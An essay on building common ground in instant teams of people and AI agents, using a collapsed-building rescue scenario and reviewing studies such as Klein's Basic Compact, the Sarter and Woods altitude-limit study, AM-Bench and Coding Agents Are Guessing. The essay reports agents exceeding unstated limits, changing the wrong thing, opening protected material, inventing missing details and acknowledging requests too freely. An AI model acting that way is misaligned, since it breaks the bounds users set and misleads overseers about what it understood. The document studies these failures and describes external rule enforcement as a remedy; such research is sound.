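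Explicit agreement can deal with both problems, and a small field study suggests that a few minutes spent reaching it help a lot. For *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (computer-supported cooperative work), Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg sent ten groups of three students across a campus to find a virtual object. Each student carried a tablet with a proximity sensor and a shared map, on which written notes faded after four minutes. Groups had three minutes to plan and up to thirty to search. Afterwards the researchers played back each group's movements and asked the players how they had known what their partners were doing.

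Players mentioned the plan from those three minutes more often than anything else. One group, for example, had agreed to send messages only once the sensor showed a signal, so partners who heard nothing could assume the sender had found nothing. Players mentioned messages during the search second most often, and most of those messages were short announcements that needed no reply. This fits the idea that new teams depend on agreement, but how often players mentioned something is a poor measure of how much it helped. No group searched without a plan, and all the players were students at one school who may have known the campus well.

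Reaching agreement takes time, one of the coordination costs that Klein and colleagues describe. People also lose time waiting for each other and handing work over. They keep going in the wrong direction until they hear of a change, and when something fails in work with many parts, they have to find out which part caused it. A 400-metre relay has four runners rather than twenty-four because the extra handovers would take more time than fresh runners would save. Communicating less can save time, but it makes a breakdown more likely.

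An instant team has little time to benefit from preparation. A two-minute briefing uses about 7% of a thirty-minute search and has to make up for that time within the half hour, whereas a standing crew can benefit from its preparation for years. This is one reason conventions are so valuable to strangers, who learned them in training before the building collapsed and don't have to use search time to establish them.

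### How a message goes astray

Suppose the commander radios a search crew to leave the east stairwell. The crew has to attend to the radio, perceive the words, understand them, and act on them. Clark arranged these four steps as a ladder. Any step can fail. The radio may be off, a saw may drown out the word "east", or the crew may know that staircase by another name.

Inferring downwards is fairly safe. If the crew comes out of the stairwell, it has very probably understood the order, and so must have heard it. Inferring upwards is risky, because a commander who knows that he sent the message does not know that anyone heard it, and one who hears "copy" does not know that the crew has the right staircase in mind. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, the crew would do what the commander meant only about two times in three. People still routinely infer upwards, because checking every message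 all the way to the top would take too much time.

Klein and colleagues saw one failure so often that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The second person does not realize he ought to know it, so he does not ask, and the first takes this as a sign that he knows. She then interprets whatever he does on that assumption, explaining away small oddities until something happens that she cannot explain.

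They give the example of a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms on the route and sent the aircraft another way, with the approval of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The controller there was concentrating on north-south traffic along the Florida coast and did not have complete weather data for the area that worried the captain. Assuming that the controller knew about the storms, the captain accepted the change without objecting. The dispatcher, who had turned to the thirty or so other flights in his charge, did not know that the route had been changed back. The storms trapped the aircraft to their south, where it circled until fuel ran low, and the crew then flew through the weather to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

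None of the three was careless in any obvious way. The captain relied on the controller because controllers normally know about the weather. Strangers have to use this sort of role-based trust, but here it kept him from mentioning the storms.

Asking a question does not always help. In a flight simulator study, researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing, which the crew took for a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. Watching the tape later, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had answered honestly because he could keep it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. If the captain had explained why he was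 asking, the first officer would have known to mention the poor handling.

Klein and colleagues therefore doubt that reporting messages back does much good in general, and have more faith in explaining the purpose of an instruction. A person who misunderstands an instruction without noticing has no reason to spell out her version of it, and a person who notices will ask. If the commander adds that the east stairwell is filling with gas, a medic who was about to bring a stretcher down it can work out that she needs another route.

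They also think that no procedure can prevent these breakdowns altogether, and they list inexperience in working together first among the typical causes. But they drew the pattern from incidents selected for study, so it is good evidence of how coordination fails but little evidence of how often it fails in new teams compared with old ones.

### What common ground does for trust

Common ground reduces how much trust a person needs to act. Suppose the medic is lying under a slab that a firefighter has propped up. If she knows his service always calls out before moving a prop, she only has to trust him to follow that rule. If she knows nothing about how he works, she has to trust him not to do any of the many things that could bring the slab down. He can explain the rule in ten seconds, but he would need weeks to prove he is reliable.

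Better common ground can also lower trust. If the firefighter mentions that he has never used this type of prop, the medic knows more and should probably stay out.

Common ground also depends on trust. Klein and colleagues write that everyone in a joint activity has to be reasonably confident that the others will meet their responsibilities under the Basic Compact. If the medic doubts that the commander will tell her when the plan changes, knowing the plan is of little use to her, and she has to keep checking. Strangers have not yet built the common ground that could give them this confidence, so at first it has to come from swift trust. Klein and colleagues say that people continually renew the compact, so once it exists, each kept promise can strengthen it.

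More trust is not always better at this point, because people who trust each other check less, and checking is how they find out that they have lost common ground. A more suspicious captain would have asked the second controller about the storms. Pilots and controllers have time for few such questions on a busy day, but members of an instant team know they are strangers, which gives them an excuse to ask questions that would sound insulting from an old colleague.

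### Choosing a shelter

The account so far rests mostly on examples and analysis. In *Supporting Common Ground and Awareness in Emergency Management Planning*, Convertino, Mentis and colleagues (2011) tried to measure common ground as it grew. They put 156 people with little experience of emergency planning into 52 groups of three. In each group, one member played an expert in public works, one in the environment and one in mass care. In each of three rounds, the groups had about 20 minutes to decide which of four shelters should take a family stranded in a floodplain.

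The researchers gave each member nine facts about the shelters' drawbacks, such as an access road that crossed the floodplain. The best shelter had four drawbacks and the others had seven each. But the researchers distributed the facts so that every member knew of two drawbacks to the best shelter and only one to some other shelter, and so started out favouring a worse choice. A group could see which shelter was best only by pooling what its members knew. This is a reasonable model of a team of specialists, who risk discussing only what they all already know.

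Twelve groups sat around a table with paper maps and coloured sticky notes. Twenty groups worked in separate rooms, talking through microphones and using software that gave everyone a private map next to a shared one. The last twenty groups also worked apart, using an improved version of the software that listed every note on the shared map in a table, along with its author's role and the time.

| | Paper, same room | First software, separate rooms | Second software, separate rooms |
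|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbacks mentioned in discussion | 72% | 52% | 66% |
| Remarks that checked or confirmed understanding, round 1 | 36% | 34% | 50% |
| Minutes to decide, round 1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Minutes to decide, round 3 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| How often groups chose the best shelter | Least | Most | In between |

Groups became about 30% faster between the first round and the third, whatever tools they had. The slowest and fastest conditions differed by only about 16% in the first round, so two rounds of working together increased speed more than the best software did. In the paper groups, the average turn shrank from 8.6 words to 7.0, and in all three conditions members came to offer more information unasked and spent less of their talk answering questions. These changes are what one would expect if members were learning what their partners needed to know.

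It is unclear how much of that gain came from common ground. Every group kept the same members and roles throughout, so people were getting used to the task, the maps and each other at the same time. Reshuffling some of the groups before the third round would have been a fairer test. If the reshuffled groups had been just as fast, the gain would have come from learning the task and the maps.

The decisions are harder to explain. The groups using paper mentioned the largest share of the drawbacks but still chose the best shelter least often. The groups with the second software discussed more drawbacks than those with the first and decided faster, but chose slightly worse. Convertino and colleagues call this last result odd and do not explain it. Perhaps groups whose members understand each other easily also agree too easily. The experiment gives some support to the claim that common ground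 helps a new team decide faster, but much less to the claim that it helps the team decide correctly.

The comparison between paper and software is also hard to interpret because only the paper groups shared a room. And the experiment was about planning, so nobody had to choose a shelter while the water was rising.

### Does the idea explain anything?

Some researchers who study people at work would prefer not to use the concept of common ground. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) tried to apply Clark's theory to a recording of keyhole surgery on the abdomen and ran into difficulties. They called common ground "a confusing metaphor" and advised others to describe joint activity without it.

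An earlier paper by a group that included both of them shows what troubled them. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues analysed the removal of a gallbladder in a teaching hospital. The senior surgeon had done the operation more than 1,200 times and the resident had taken part in 80 or 90, while the medical student was seeing his first. Before cutting, the surgeons had to use a video screen to find the small artery that feeds the gallbladder. The resident pointed it out six times before the student gave a tentative sign that he saw it, and nobody could check what he was seeing. Then the senior surgeon said "That may be right", which the resident took as the beginning of "right hepatic", the name of a different artery. The two surgeons went back to searching. They had not noticed that they might disagree until the resident started teaching the student.

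The objection is that a recording contains only words, gestures and movements. An analyst who says that the surgeons "had common ground" has not observed it, and may only be restating that the operation went smoothly. Even if the surgeons were looking at the same screen, they may not have had common ground, because what a person can see there depends on training.

Clark's criterion, that people need to understand each other well enough for current purposes, answers part of this. The student's tentative yes was enough for a lesson but nowhere near enough for cutting an artery, and *Dissecting Common Ground* makes the same distinction. Nova and colleagues add that the critics were attacking Clark's early work and treating common ground as a store of ideas in people's heads. In his later work it includes explicit agreements and visible features of the setting, which an observer can record.

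That reply is partly fair, but an observer who records an agreement still does not know whether both parties understood it the same way, as the flight to Miami shows. Koschmann (2016) renewed the criticism in *The Trouble with Common Ground*, arguing that Clark's model does not properly explain how meaning emerges step by step as people interact. He prefers to start from the philosopher Alfred Schütz, who described how one person's purpose in asking becomes the other's reason for answering.

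The dispute matters in practice to a commander, who can never inspect the common ground between himself and the medic. He can only see whether she heads for the right staircase, so he should look for that kind of evidence early, while a mistake is still easy to correct. Klein and colleagues would agree. They cite the surgery as a warning that people can wrongly think they are looking at the same thing. One of them, Paul Feltovich, also worked on the surgery paper and evidently still found the concept useful.

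Another criticism is that common ground gets credit for work that organisations do. Schmidt (2016), in *Treacherous Ground*, argues that researchers should explain cooperative work by describing how an organisation divides up tasks and trains people, the standards of their profession, and the tools and procedures they use. Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2010), in *Can you see the cystic artery yet?*, re-examined the gallbladder operation and made a related point. The team knew from the standard procedure that there was an artery to look for, and roughly when, so the surgeons only had to agree on which strand of tissue it was.

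Klein and colleagues can accommodate much of this, since they include conventions and training in what people bring to the work. Schmidt's emphasis is still useful for instant teams, because an emergency service can rewrite a procedure or run a joint exercise but cannot directly change what two strangers believe about each other.

Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005), in *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations*, accept common ground but consider it not enough for complex work. They add communities of practice, which are groups whose members have learned the same way of doing a job; social capital, the goodwill built through satisfying dealings with others; and the growth of people's skills as they deal with hard problems. They illustrate this with an invented forest fire. Joe and Faraz, firefighters from different companies, meet for the first time on a canyon ridge.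 Joe reads Faraz's company off his vest. Faraz overhears Joe's radio and asks where a certain creek lies. After that, neither needs to suggest driving the fire towards the water. Hours later, when the control centre offers Joe a rest, he sees Faraz shake his head slightly, and both stay.

The first part of the story is ordinary grounding, and the strangers' shared plan comes from their training, which Clark would count as common ground between members of the same community. The main addition is goodwill, which helps explain why two exhausted strangers keep going when knowing the same facts does not. But the story is invented, so it can only illustrate the theory. Carroll and colleagues also complain that short laboratory tasks leave out most of what matters in real teamwork. Carroll and Rosson later helped run the shelter experiments, which are short laboratory tasks, though the researchers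 modelled them on real emergency-planning exercises.

Joe and Faraz are also an easy pair because they have the same trade, and each can guess what the other would do with a shovel and an axe. The medic at the collapsed building has a different trade from the commander and may have even less in common with the drone.

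## Why is common ground harder to build with an agent than with a person?

The commander and the medic have different trades, but both have been tired and frightened, and both would expect a crying child to matter more than keeping to a search pattern. They share that much common ground before they meet. The drone and the planning agent have only what their developers built in and what the team tells them on the day.

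Adding a machine also changes the work left for people. Klein and colleagues compare automation to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult scrubs less but has to watch the child. Their 2005 chapter lists six requirements that software or a robot has to meet, at least to some degree, to be a "team player".

### Six requirements

An agent must be able to enter the Basic Compact, which means taking on the team's goals and a role of its own, signalling when it cannot carry on, and recognising when a person is dropping out. A drone breaks the compact if it flies back to recharge without telling the medic, who is waiting in the dark for its lamp.

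Interpredictability has to work in both directions. An agent should behave predictably and show what it is doing and what it will do next. Wiener observed in 1989 that the most advanced flight systems often left airline pilots wondering about both. The agent also has to read people's signals. If the medic stops answering for a minute, a colleague would guess that she is busy, while the planning agent might mark her as free and send her a new task.

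Goals change during a search, so people need to see which goals an agent is pursuing and be able to renegotiate them. Klein and colleagues complain that traditional planning software turns a set of goals into a complete plan, as if nothing would change afterwards. Such a planner might keep sending crews to the fullest wing after the commander has decided that the wing is too unstable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that people may distrust even an AI system that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have and its goals then diverge from theirs. For example, a medic who sees one casualty may distrust a planner that has forty reports and calls her away.

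Joint work runs in phases, and everyone needs evidence that a phase is over. Klein and colleagues find that agents sometimes fail to report when they have finished or abandoned a task. If the drone abandons its search of the second floor halfway through and sends nothing, the medic sees an empty map and may conclude that the floor is clear.

Teammates also direct each other's attention. Suppose ice builds up on a wing and the automation compensates more and more without showing it. When the automation reaches its limit, the crew suddenly has to take over an aircraft whose condition has been worsening for some time. A human pilot at the controls would have mentioned the growing effort. Designers usually add an alarm, but they have to pick a threshold, and the alarm tends to sound too often or too late. A shared display is not enough either. In one military exercise, a brigade commander saw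 an important event appear on the large common map and still radioed a staff member about it, because the map could not show him whether the staff member had noticed.

An agent also has to limit the time and effort its teammates spend coordinating with it. If the medic needs 30 seconds to check each of the drone's reports, checking twenty takes ten minutes, a third of a thirty-minute search.

People break all of these rules too, but they can usually notice and correct the problem. Klein and colleagues doubted that machines could, writing that "no form of automation today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact people make with each other. At best, they thought, a future agent might join a team as a young child does, taking words literally, anticipating badly and missing nuance. Their example was an online route service that could find the fastest or shortest route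 but not the least confusing one, which depends on the streets and landmarks the driver already knows.

### The missing altitude limits

Klein and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 2000. A pilot is preparing to land on runway 24 left. He has programmed the flight automation with the controller's altitude limits for several points on the way down. Then some equipment fails, and the controller moves him to the parallel runway, 24 right. He changes the runway in the automation, which accepts the change and starts to act on it.

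The altitude limits still apply. But the designers built the system to delete the earlier entries when the pilot makes a new one, so it now flies the descent without them. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display.

Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed at some point but could not recover before the aircraft exceeded the limits. The other 2 caught it in time.

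The pilots' assumption was reasonable. People often predict a colleague by asking what they would do in her place, which works fairly well because colleagues think in similar ways. A pilot who imagines himself as the copilot would keep the limits, since moving to the next runway has no bearing on them. The same method gives the wrong answer about the software, which had no record of why the limits mattered. It also fails without warning, because the automation accepted the new runway just as a copilot who understood everything would have. The pilot inferred from this that the software knew what he wanted.

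Eighteen pilots are a small sample, and an experiment built around one quirk cannot show how often pilots run into such quirks in service. Still, these pilots were experienced and their machine follows the same rule every time, while a medic in the DARPA final might have had only an hour with her machine.

The same thing could easily happen at the collapsed building. Suppose the commander sends the drone to the east wing and tells it to keep out of the stairwell, where its downdraught might loosen masonry above a crew. Ten minutes later he sends it to the west wing. A human scout would still keep out of the stairwell. Whether the drone does depends on its software, and the commander can't predict that by imagining what he would do in its place.

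### An agent that keeps adjusting

Developers could try to build agents that learn what their teammates expect, but Klein and colleagues warn that a more adaptive agent is harder to predict. The flight software deleted the limits every time, so a pilot who had fallen into the trap once could learn the rule. Software that kept or deleted the limits depending on how it assessed the situation might be right more often, but the pilot would have to work out each time which it would do.

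Klein points out that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's working style, the more reluctant operators may be to change their own behaviour, because the system's changes confuse them.

An instant team is probably better off with a predictable agent than a flexible one. If a drone always circles twice over a casualty, the medic knows by the third casualty what circling means. If it then drops the second circle because she has started responding faster, it saves a few seconds but she loses a signal. Over a year together she might learn the more flexible pattern, and then the flexible drone could well be the better teammate. Klein and colleagues argue that this trade-off exists but don't measure it, so their work doesn't show how many hours a team needs together before flexibility becomes the better choice.

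### Assistant or collaborator?

William Clancey, a computer scientist who studied field scientists at work, objected to calling work between people and agents teamwork. He watched a biologist and a geologist collect rocks together. The geologist identified rocks for the biologist and explained how they had formed, but when they found one that both wanted, the geologist kept it for his own research. Each had a personal project, which Clancey considered part of a person's sense of who she is and wants to become. He argued that a machine can have a job or a task, but without consciousness it cannot have a project, and so cannot share one with a person. He therefore preferred to call agents assistants.

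Klein and colleagues agree that working with a machine is very different from working with a person, but they keep words like "teamwork" because the concept may help developers build automation that surprises people less.

That reply is practical, and it leaves open whether the words are accurate. But Clancey's standard is so high that two people driving in convoy are only coordinating, and he allows that machines can coordinate with people. Most of what the medic needs from the drone is coordination in this sense, which means keeping to the plan and reporting when it changes. His objection matters more for the Basic Compact, which requires each party to put some of its own goals aside, because the drone has no goals of its own. It will never leave early because it is tired, but it also has no reputation to protect and loses nothing by letting the medic down.

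### When the AI is a person

Some of the difficulty may come from what people believe about machines. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* isolated these beliefs by studying 46 all-human teams. In two of the conditions, the researchers led participants to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. The teams completed a simulated teamwork task and then gave interviews about it.

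The interviews differed depending on who or what participants thought was on their team. This appears to be the study behind the complaint, relayed by Schmutz and colleagues, that an AI teammate makes a shared understanding harder to build.

The label itself may have reduced common ground. People who think they are talking to software may explain and check less, and a human partner who receives their curt messages will then understand less. Interviews cannot show whether that happened, because they record how the work felt. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* offers more direct evidence. It compared participants' impression of how well the team thought together with a measure of how similar the teammates' mental models, their working pictures of the task, were. Believing that a teammate was artificial changed the impression but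 had no significant effect on the similarity. This does not prove that the label left mental models unchanged, but it suggests that people's sense of common ground can shift while the common ground itself stays about the same.

The word "agent" in the briefing may therefore affect how the medic sees the drone before it takes off. Calling the drone a person would not remove that effect, but a briefing could tell her which of her expectations are justified.

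### What fluent language has changed

The flight automation in the simulator could not discuss altitude limits. The planning agent runs on a language model, so the commander can ask it whether it still has the stairwell rule. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* why common ground is still difficult to build. Language-model agents can attempt a huge and changing range of tasks, but their competence is uneven, so users struggle to work out what a given agent can do. The same request can produce different results at different times. Several agents may pass a job between them, each with different information. And because these agents can use tools, a misunderstanding can lead to a purchase or a deleted file as well as a bad answer.

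Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean only that the person and the agent agree about the state of things and what is likely to happen. They do not suggest that the agent understands as a person does, so Clancey could probably accept their use of the term.

People also use more than text to reach an understanding. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) found that players used gaze, movement and the handling of objects as well as speech. A medic who sees a firefighter glance up at a cracked beam can learn of the danger even if the firefighter never mentions it.

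*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured grounding in logs of people using chat assistants. The assistants tried to clarify something in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for their users, so the abstract reports that the models were three times less likely to clarify. But in conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns, so the gap may be due more to the role of assistant than to the use of a language model.

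More tellingly, they found that users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chat assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. The chat assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. The chat assistants also acknowledged requests too freely, which gives a false sense of understanding. The logs come from OpenAI models several generations old, and the human assistants had somewhat different tasks.

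People also set a lower standard for clarification than one might expect. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), they rarely asked about an ambiguous phrase and instead acted on their best guess. In one example, a language model given the words "the previous one" did ask, and offered the two possible meanings. A rescue team would soon switch off an agent that asked about every ambiguous phrase on the radio.

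### Asking when it matters

A team needs an agent that asks when a wrong guess would cause serious problems. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* on 48 computing tasks. They wrote a full version of each task, then versions in which the goal, the background information, or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do were vague or missing. Five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and operates its tools), attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

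| What the instructions left out | Runs that asked for clarification | Runs that finished the task | Runs that finished within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0% |

The last row resembles the cockpit. The agents finished the job about as often as they did with full instructions, but none finished it within the limits. The comparison isn't exact, because the pilot had stated his limits. These agents never received theirs, so it is unsurprising that they broke them. The 4.9% figure is more worrying. An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't work without one, but it can keep working without knowing the limits. Some of the limits protected private or secret material, and a careful newcomer would probably have checked before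 opening it.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if somebody had fully answered every question they asked. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing, because hardly any of those agents had asked.

The agents were also not very predictable. On the incomplete versions, those running in the Codex harness succeeded in at least one of three attempts 36.1% of the time, but in all three only 9.7% of the time. A medic who had watched such an agent succeed once would have learned little about whether it would succeed again.

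Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how much damage a mistake could do. They took 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and phrased each in 32 ways. Across the five combinations of agent and model tested, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. In the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the job required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time.

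The agents asked more often when the instruction left open which file or service it meant. Ji and colleagues think this is because the agent could see the candidates and had something definite to ask about. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). In Clark and Brennan's account, the criterion for mutual understanding rises with the stakes, but the agents' criterion barely changed.

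Some agents also stopped without asking. One model, running in a general-purpose harness, asked in 10.5% of runs and in 25.7% produced only an analysis, a plan or a trial run, leaving the job undone and the user with no question to answer. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness, so its failure to ask was partly due to the software around it.

These results probably overstate the problem for the best current agents. Ji and colleagues used small models and switched off the confirmations that normally precede risky commands. They also described the dangers only in the text of an instruction, whereas the drone might see a crew below through its cameras.

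Long exchanges may make matters worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test of ten language models in which all tended to ask too little, increasingly so as the dialogue went on. It also cites work in which agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models that interpret images stayed overconfident, and that their requests for clarification did not track their uncertainty. The human pairs in that comparison had 60 rounds to settle on names for things, while the models, like an instant team, had no such history.

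### Can an agent now keep the Basic Compact?

Agents can learn to ask for clarification more often. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone was not enough, because models then asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was necessary about 84% of the time. It still misjudged roughly one instruction in six, in a test without time pressure.

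Asking also affects trust, whether or not it improves the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which a system's visible efforts at grounding, such as explaining what it had failed to understand, strengthened users' trust that it was processing what they told it. The paper distinguishes feeling understood from receiving a correct answer. A planner that reads back every order in fluent English may therefore reassure the commander more than it should. Klein and colleagues already doubted the value of people reporting messages back, and a language model can easily produce a convincing paraphrase.

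The comparison with a literal-minded child no longer fits current language models well. They can interpret a request for the least confusing route and ask which landmarks the driver knows. They can also accept a role, report a change of plan and explain what they will do next, so they can perform most of the separate acts that the Basic Compact requires, at least in text.

The claim that no automation could enter the compact *fully* has held up better. The compact commits each party to look for and repair gaps in common ground, including gaps that nobody has mentioned. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested did worst at this. A person can fail in the same way, as the captain did on the flight to Miami. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues gave their incomplete instructions to human newcomers, so the size of the remaining difference between people and agents is unknown.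 The agents in both studies also worked alone on computing tasks, with no teammate waiting for them.

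## What helps an agent fit into a team at short notice?

Agents rarely ask about limits that nobody has told them about. Better training may change that, but today a commander can only make sure the agent is told more. An emergency service can do much of this months ahead by settling what the agent's job is and what it must never do. The commander can add a little in the minutes before a search. Anything else has to be explained while people are crawling through rubble, when each message takes some of their attention.

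Without this preparation, a new agent may well make a team worse at working together. Schmutz and colleagues report that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication, and trust.

### A job that people recognise

A commander can tell most of what a medic will do from the job title. An agent's title could be as informative if rescue services agreed on a few standard jobs for agents and taught them to everyone. Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx describe three such jobs in *Team Design Patterns for participatory development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, for a system that helps with incidents involving hazardous substances. The system uses weather services, chemical sensors and responders' reports to show where a gas cloud is and where it is heading. It can be an informing agent, which keeps responders up to date, an advising agent, which also recommends what to do, or a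 deciding agent, which can make decisions and carry them out.

In an online survey, first responders worked through two incidents with a simulated informing or advising agent. They then learned about the deciding agent and said whether they would accept it. Their answers varied with the decision and with their own expertise. For deciding where to send gas measurement teams, hazardous-materials officers, who are experts at this, tended to want an agent with less responsibility, while on-scene commanders, who know less about it, tended to want the agent to do more.

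That preference makes sense for a busy commander, but it means the people least able to spot a bad decision are the most eager to hand it over. The survey also recorded what responders thought they would like, which may differ from what would work. But the three jobs are easy to name in a briefing, and one agent can hold different jobs for different decisions. At the collapsed building, the drone decides its own route but only informs the medic about casualties, while the planner advises.

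### A newcomer called Vero

People also have their own idea of what a machine is for. Larson's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, tested what happens when an agent does not fit that idea. In the trial, 149 people in 63 teams of two or three met on video calls. Each team first worked for 20 minutes without an agent. Members ranked objects by their usefulness in a survival scenario, and Larson scored the ranking against an expert's. Then they listed as many new uses for an object as they could.

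Next they watched a video, about five minutes long, on the origins, abilities and expected behavior of Vero, an AI that would join them. Vero then joined them for two more 20-minute rounds of similar tasks. Vero was actually a research assistant reading from a script behind an animated background, but about 93% of participants believed it was a technology.

Larson randomly assigned Vero one of three jobs in each team. In some teams it did only taskwork, which meant offering facts about the objects, opinions on the ranking and ideas for the list. In others it did only teamwork, such as encouraging everyone to share ideas, keeping the group on task and calming disagreements. In the rest it did both.

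After the video, all three groups expected about the same of Vero, with average ratings between 3.62 and 3.72 out of 5. After two rounds of work, teams whose Vero did only taskwork rated it 3.91, and those whose Vero did both taskwork and teamwork rated it 3.93. The rating for the teamwork-only Vero had fallen to 2.85. Teams with that Vero also did worse on the survival ranking, where Larson's statistics imply that Vero's job accounted for between 40% and 50% of the variation among teams in both rounds. Vero's job made no detectable difference to the lists of uses.

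The survival scores are partly unsurprising, because the taskwork script contained information that helped with the ranking. Every team had a Vero, so the trial can't show whether any team did better than it would have without an agent. Larson showed everyone a video, so it isn't clear that the five minutes of introduction helped.

The ratings are more useful for an instant team. People seem to have expected answers from a machine, and they disliked one that only offered encouragement. Larson concludes that teams did not object to an agent managing teamwork as long as it did taskwork too. So if the medic hears from the planning agent mainly when it requests a status report, she may give up on it before it suggests anything useful.

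Even a welcome agent could require adjustment. Teams with a taskwork Vero were more likely than the teamwork-only teams to say that they had changed their roles and refocused their efforts to accommodate it. Teams that reported more of this adjustment also performed better in the last round, though that may only be because Vero's job affected both. In an earlier pilot with 12 student teams, a similar agent joined for a single round. Teams commonly complained that they hadn't had enough time to work out how best to use it, which is one reason Larson added another round, an opportunity a rescue team would not have.

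### Guidelines for language-model teammates

Researchers have started to collect advice on agents like the planner. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) presented *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, on teams of people and large language models (LLMs), at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They began with a workshop of 15 specialists, who imagined working for a company building a better teammate than Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites. The researchers then reviewed 93 papers on people working with language models and pulled out 481 recommendations, many of them duplicates. They grouped these with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines, which they later cut to 24. Some are for the agent, and others are for the person working with it, the team's designer or the organisation around them.

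Under one guideline, the agent should inform its teammates about its capabilities and limitations, and the workshop participants wanted this to happen at the very beginning. For the drone, a useful statement would name the conditions under which it fails, since "uses advanced thermal imaging" gives the medic no reason to doubt a particular report. Yurrita and colleagues made a similar correction to another guideline, which originally aimed to make the agent seem more competent. After experts questioned this, the aim became to calibrate trust, so that people's impression of the agent's competence matches what it can do.

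A second guideline is about how people check the agent's output. In an early version, the agent was supposed to provide explanations. Experts pointed out that step-by-step explanations could also make people rely on the agent too much, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "explanations" to "information". Under the final set, the agent should provide data sources, signs of uncertainty and ways to give feedback. A drone that followed the guideline would send the medic the thermal image with each casualty marker, label the marker "probable" or "possible", and let her correct it with one tap. She could judge the image in two seconds, while a fluent paragraph explaining why the shape was probably a person would take longer to read and might persuade her even when it was wrong.

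Ten more experts then judged the guidelines. Each read a story in which a person and an AI assistant had run into trouble over health, travel, legal work or programming, and thought of actions that would have prevented it. Five did this in a survey, though Yurrita and colleagues discarded one set of answers because its quality had dropped noticeably. The other five reasoned aloud. They generally considered the guidelines relevant to programming and legal work.

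The experts had more doubts about the travel assistant. "Who is the team here?" one asked. They saw a traveller's dealings with such an assistant as a one-off, whereas the guidelines assume a team that goes through repeated cycles of work. An instant team is also a one-off, so it can use the guidelines about capabilities, tasks and status but will break up before it can use the ones about learning from past interactions. All of this is expert opinion on paper, from 25 people who all worked at academic institutions. Yurrita and colleagues say that organisations still need to evaluate the guidelines and adapt them to real work.

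In *Towards Design Pattern For Common Ground In Human-Artificial Intelligence Interaction*, Tolzin and Leimeister (2026) identified five mechanisms for building common ground through a literature review and turned each into a design pattern, which is a written solution to a recurring problem. A pattern also describes the context in which the problem arises, the competing pressures involved, and the consequences of adopting the solution. Recording the consequences would be valuable to a rescue service, because whoever proposes a new status message would have to write down its drawbacks. Experts reviewed these patterns too, which led to four main changes, but their approval doesn't show that the patterns work in a team.

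### Limits that the agent cannot forget

Yurrita and colleagues suggest building guidelines into an agent through its training or its system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation starts. Both methods rely on the agent to comply. That is enough for a guideline like "keep messages short", where an occasional lapse does little harm, but a rule like "stay out of the stairwell while a crew is below" needs a safeguard that works even if the agent doesn't comply.

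A separate program can enforce limits on an agent by checking each action it proposes against a list of rules, then allowing the action, blocking it or referring it to a person. Yurrita and colleagues recommend adapting this kind of outside control from older research on multi-agent systems, because developers currently steer language-model agents mostly by exchanging prompts, which makes errors hard to contain. Their workshop participants wanted similar limits on an office agent. They thought it should have to ask for consent and should not be able to make payments or modify files on its own.

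A rule outside the flight plan would have helped the pilots in the runway experiment, where the altitude limits disappeared because they were part of the plan the pilot was changing. If the stairwell rule is in the drone's flight controller, separate from its current task, it will still apply after the commander sends the drone to the west wing and back. The rule also doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is missing, which the agents that Huang and colleagues tested did badly. The medic needs less trust too, because she relies on the few lines of code that keep the drone out of stairwells instead of on its judgement.

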